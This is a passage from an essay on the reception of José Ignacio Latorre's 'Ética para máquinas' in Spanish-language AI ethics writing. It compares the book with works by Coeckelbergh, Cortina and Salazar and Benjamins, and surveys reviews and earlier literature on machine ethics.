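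Latorre points out that nobody could pass the blame for Hiroshima to the bomb. This is easy to accept because the bomb decided nothing, but it is less clear whether the same holds for a car that chooses when to brake. In 2026, Latorre proposed a social contract that would give AI duties. An AI with legal duties might be liable for breaking them, which would give the company behind it the excuse that Estebaranz Escribano's unnamed critics worried about.

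### A critical note on another book

Spanish philosophers did write critically about other books on AI and ethics in these years. Jon Rueda's *¿Automatizando la mejora moral humana?* (2023), an eleven-page critical note in the philosophy journal *Daimon*, discusses a volume about human enhancement edited by Francisco Lara and Julian Savulescu. As the title indicates, the note is about whether AI could automate the moral improvement of humans.

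That is nearly the reverse of the ethical decline Latorre describes, and a philosopher could have used it to argue against him. A machine that asked people to defend their decisions and pointed out what they had overlooked would give them practice in moral judgement. Whether AI weakens that judgement would then depend on how engineers design it and how people use it. Latorre moved partway towards this view in 2026 with the sealed verdict.

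## The book's place among Spanish-language works on AI ethics

Two uses of *Ética para máquinas* by others are clear enough to describe. Camelo's article on the Vatican document takes from it the position that AI must obey human norms, and a philosophy teacher in Salamanca put it on a reading list. Elizalde also cites Latorre, but for the social contract Latorre proposed seven years after the book.

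The Pontifical University of Salamanca (UPSA) offers an online master's in the ethical governance of AI. The guide to one of its compulsory courses for 2026–27, *Ética, conciencia y libertad*, includes Latorre's book in a reading list of about fifty works. The entry has no comment, and the list isn't very selective. It has one introduction to AI ethics twice, along with Karel Čapek's play about robots and a novel by Philip K. Dick.

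The book is an odd choice for the course. The syllabus includes Latorre's question of which ethical system a computer should adopt, but students are also supposed to learn the philosophical reasons why an intelligence cannot, strictly speaking, be artificial, and Latorre assumes that it can. Their whole grade depends on an essay that defends a thesis and discusses the alternatives, so the book may be included for students to argue against.

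Neither example shows how often people cite the book. Counting the citations would require searching Google Scholar and the thesis collections of Spanish and Latin American universities.

### Four books for different readers

Latorre's book can be compared with three others available in Spanish. In 2021 Cátedra published the Spanish edition of *Ética de la inteligencia artificial*, an introduction by Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna. *¿Qué tipo de cíborgs queremos ser?* (Criado and Coeckelbergh, 2023), a conversation for the Madrid magazine *Minerva*, covers the main ideas of Coeckelbergh's book. *El algoritmo y yo* (Salazar and Benjamins, 2021) is a popular guide to living with algorithms. In *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (2024), Adela Cortina, emeritus professor of ethics and political philosophy at Valencia, asks whether AI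 should serve people or replace them. Her publisher, Paidós, and Latorre's, Ariel, both belong to Planeta.

| Book | Author's field | Intended reader | Main question | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latorre | Quantum physics | General public | What ethics should people give to machines that will surpass them? | Expects it |
| Coeckelbergh | Philosophy of technology | Newcomers to the subject | How can people live well with the AI they already use? | Sets it aside |
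| Cortina | Moral and political philosophy | Educated readers, including philosophers | Should AI serve people or replace them? | Suspects ideology |
| *El algoritmo y yo* | Journalism and computer science | Ordinary users and professionals | How can people get along with algorithms day to day? | Gives it no chapter |

Latorre and Coeckelbergh start from almost the same idea. Latorre calls an ape with a bone an "augmented human", and Coeckelbergh told Criado that people have always lived with technology and in that sense are cyborgs. Latorre then asks what happens when the tool surpasses its user. Coeckelbergh thinks it is a mistake to treat technology as something separate from people, whether as a threat or as a successor. People made it and it is part of how they live, so he asks which ways of living with machines make a good life. He says he wrote his book partly against those who describe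 the future in terms of superintelligence.

His approach works well for existing problems, such as privacy, biased decisions and companies owning the places where people argue about politics. It is less useful if Latorre is right. A good arrangement between people and machines must be one that people can still change.

Coeckelbergh also has a better account of artificial companions. Latorre expects people to insult theirs. Coeckelbergh says that mistreating a robot is wrong even if the robot feels nothing, because it damages the character of the person who does it. He also worries about a society in which some people live at leisure while machines do the work. He calls these people tragic figures because machines cannot give them recognition in Hegel's sense, roughly the respect of someone whose respect counts. A gentle artificial voice can help an old woman through the evening, but it cannot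 give her that recognition.

### Latorre in somebody else's guide

Latorre wrote two short texts for *El algoritmo y yo*, so it isn't an independent point of comparison. Salazar and Benjamins arrange their book as a week, with work on Monday, health on Tuesday and so on, and end each day with quick advice. Dozens of guests, including the philosophers Daniel Innerarity and Victoria Camps, contribute opinions.

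In one of his texts, "Inteligencia compartida" (shared intelligence), Latorre says that AI will change people most through their emotional lives. He again predicts kind voices for the old, and adds an infinitely patient artificial teacher for children. He is more cheerful here than in his own book, and more interested in law. Without laws, he writes, abuses by governments, corporations and unscrupulous people will be the norm. The law also has to anticipate accidents involving self-driving cars.

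He still calls a future with intelligent machines unstoppable, "nos guste o no" (whether we like it or not). His evidence is that nobody wants an operation without anaesthetic or a 100-kilometre walk to see a relative. This shows that people keep machines and techniques they find useful, but not that they have to accept each new one on any terms, since anaesthesia itself is under strict medical control.

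The third of Salazar and Benjamins's seven closing recommendations is very close to Latorre's idea of ethical decline. Like him, they start from a comparison with weakened muscles, and they warn that people who let AI decide for them too often may become very easy to dominate. They suggest "gimnasios de la mente" (gyms for the mind) as a remedy. They don't credit Latorre. Either side may have influenced the other, or all three may have noticed the same thing independently. The danger they describe is political, whereas Latorre fears for people's moral judgement.

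They next recommend that the person who follows the algorithm always bear final responsibility, "al menos por ahora" (at least for now). This benefits whoever built the algorithm. Elsewhere in the guide they explain that deep learning is hard for people to understand, so it seems unfair to make a patient answer for advice that even the doctor can't check.

The guide's best ethical example is medical. A developer usually tries to reduce false positives (healthy people the system calls ill) and false negatives (ill people it calls healthy) together, which makes sense only if both mistakes do equal harm. The harms are unequal with COVID-19, because a false positive confines a healthy family unnecessarily, while a false negative lets an infectious person go out and meet others.

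Suppose letting an infected person go out is nine times as bad as confining a healthy one. If someone has a probability *p* of being infected, the expected harm is 9*p* if they go out and 1 − *p* if they are confined. Confinement is better when 9*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, so the system should advise it whenever the probability is above 10 percent. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent. The nine is invented, but somebody has to choose a number like it, and that choice builds an ethical judgment into the machine. A programmer would learn more from this example than from Latorre's example of the bank robber.

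### Forecast or ideology

In her third chapter, Cortina asks whether transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits, is a forecast or an ideology. She writes in a section heading that the first ethical duty of the technosciences is not to deceive. Martínez-Villa explains in a 2026 review of the book that Cortina thinks scientists may sketch possible futures as a guide but may not present them as established fact, and that they should be open about the economic interests involved.

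In the magazine article *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?*, which has the same title as her own book, Cortina (2025) recalls that people who feared AI and people who were excited by it both demanded an ethics for it. Some scientists went further and promised an end to disease, ageing and death, and a new species, superior to humans, with built-in values such as love and compassion.

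Cortina does not name Latorre in that passage or in the chapter where she discusses ethics for machines, so she is not replying to him, but her distinction is useful for reading his work. Latorre sketches a possible future, which she allows, when he writes "if the Singularity is reached", but he presents a forecast as settled when he writes in 2026 that people will inevitably be less intelligent than their machines.

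Cortina points out that researchers who promise superhuman machines attract millions in investment. This is a good reason to check their forecasts, but it doesn't settle whether they are true, since a correct forecast would attract money as well.

Cortina makes a more interesting objection to putting morals into machines through the story of H. G. Wells's Doctor Moreau, who operates on animals to make them human and has them recite a law every day: don't walk on all fours, don't eat meat. The animals eventually burn the place down, kill him and go back to the jungle. Cortina suggests that they failed because understanding a moral law takes a human body and a moral sense. She draws on Kant, who held that people have natural dispositions, including conscience and self-respect, without which they could not hear the call of duty at all. She sees the attempt to give machines a moral mind as Moreau's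 experiment in silicon, and calls the idea of educating them in values from before "birth" pure speculation for now.

This is a strong argument against calling a machine a moral agent, but a weaker one against Latorre's practical aim. A security robot that holds its fire because of its training has spared someone, whether or not it feels any duty. AI companies were already training chatbots on written principles when her book came out, so the attempt was no longer speculative, even if nobody could promise it would work. Moreau's animals do show that a creature can recite a rule and later abandon it, which should worry anyone who wants to give machines an ethics.

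Cortina and Latorre even use nearly the same case. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Cortina notes that a robot that can save people only by hurting the person who threatens them must obey this law and break it at the same time. Latorre's robot in the bank has the same problem. Latorre looks for an answer in Kant or Bentham, while Cortina concludes that rules need someone who can interpret the situation. She also considers virtue, human capabilities and dialogue alongside duty and utility. Her sixth chapter would be useful to readers who finish Latorre's book wondering whether Kant and Bentham offer the only choices.

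### Reviews that argue

Cortina is a far better-known moral philosopher than Latorre, but her book also got a descriptive review. *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (Martínez-Villa, 2026) is a six-page review in a Mexican journal. Martínez-Villa goes through the twelve chapters in order, calls the book a breath of fresh air and invites people to read it. He repeats several of Cortina's sentences almost word for word without quotation marks. He also says that a robot came third in a 2018 local election in Tama, Tokyo, but the candidate was a man, Michihito Matsumoto, who promised to govern with AI. The difference matters for Cortina's question of whether machines should help people or replace them.

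Martínez-Villa adds one idea of his own, that the friendlier a technology becomes, the less its users understand it. He calls this the "paradoja de la interfaz" (interface paradox). He raises no real objection to the book. Descriptive reviews are common in academia, so the two that Latorre's book received don't mean that the reviewers thought it unworthy of an argument.

Jon Rueda's critical note *¿Automatizando la mejora moral humana?* tests the reasoning of two of the twelve chapters in *Más (que) humanos*, a volume on human enhancement edited by Lara and Savulescu. In one, Aníbal Monasterio-Astobiza argues that humanity is in a trap. If people go on automating life and work, they may dehumanise themselves, but if they stop, problems such as climate change and pandemics will overwhelm them, because only machines can help to manage those. He concludes that people have to go on automating,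 and should let AI help with moral decisions too.

Rueda replies that this is too deterministic. Automation takes different forms and moves at different speeds, and even people who want a computer's help with moral decisions have several models to choose from. He also finds it circular to offer automation as the cure for a problem it caused. I give this second objection less weight, since one technology often repairs the damage of another, as sewers did for crowded cities. The first objection is good, and a reviewer could have put it to Latorre almost unchanged in 2019.

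Monasterio-Astobiza distinguishes the ethics of AI (how people should build and use it), ethics for machines (how to build systems that make moral decisions) and "moral AI" (how AI can help people decide better). Rueda also objects to the term "moral AI", because it suggests a machine that behaves well, and proposes "AI for ethics" instead. Latorre's title refers to ethics for machines, but his questions about jobs, liability and what to delegate are about the ethics of AI, and the sealed verdict he proposed in 2026 is AI for ethics.

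Well before Latorre used the phrase "ethical decline" in 2026, the idea also had a name in Spanish. Monasterio-Astobiza lists a "problema de la atrofia moral" (problem of moral atrophy), the risk that people who regularly use an artificial adviser will lose their moral skills.

Rueda worked at the same university as Lara, the book's editor, and had written with him. He recommends the book warmly but also says where an argument fails.

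### A subject seldom discussed?

Estebaranz Escribano wrote in her 2021 review that people seldom discuss what ethics to give machines. None of her three references is about AI ethics, so she probably had not surveyed the literature.

If she meant AI ethics in general, she was wrong. In 2012 the law faculty of her own university, the Complutense, published a book by Stephen Churnin on the ethical and legal challenges of AI, which is on UPSA's list. Terrones Rodríguez (2018) wrote a thirty-page article on AI for a Colombian philosophy journal while working on a doctorate about its ethical challenges. The thesis, *Inteligencia artificial responsable* (Terrones Rodríguez, 2020), argued for a technological humanism. Coeckelbergh's introduction came out in Spanish in the same year as her review.

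Her remark is more accurate if she meant only the narrower question of which morals to build into a machine. Judging by their titles, most of those books and articles are about how people should develop and use AI. The closest is *Ética en la realidad de la ilusión*, in which Zumeta Fernández and Díaz Morales (2020), two teachers at a computing university in Havana, wrote about values in robotics. Monasterio-Astobiza gave ethics for machines its own category in 2021, but he took the term from English.

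The English-language discussion was much older. Cortina traces it to around 1991, when James Gips compared ethical theories that engineers might build into robots. In 2000 Storrs Hall published a text called "Ethics for Machines", the same title Latorre used in Spanish nineteen years later. Because this work was in English, someone who read only Spanish could reasonably have thought in 2021 that the subject was new. By 2024 Cortina described "ética para máquinas" as a very common label.
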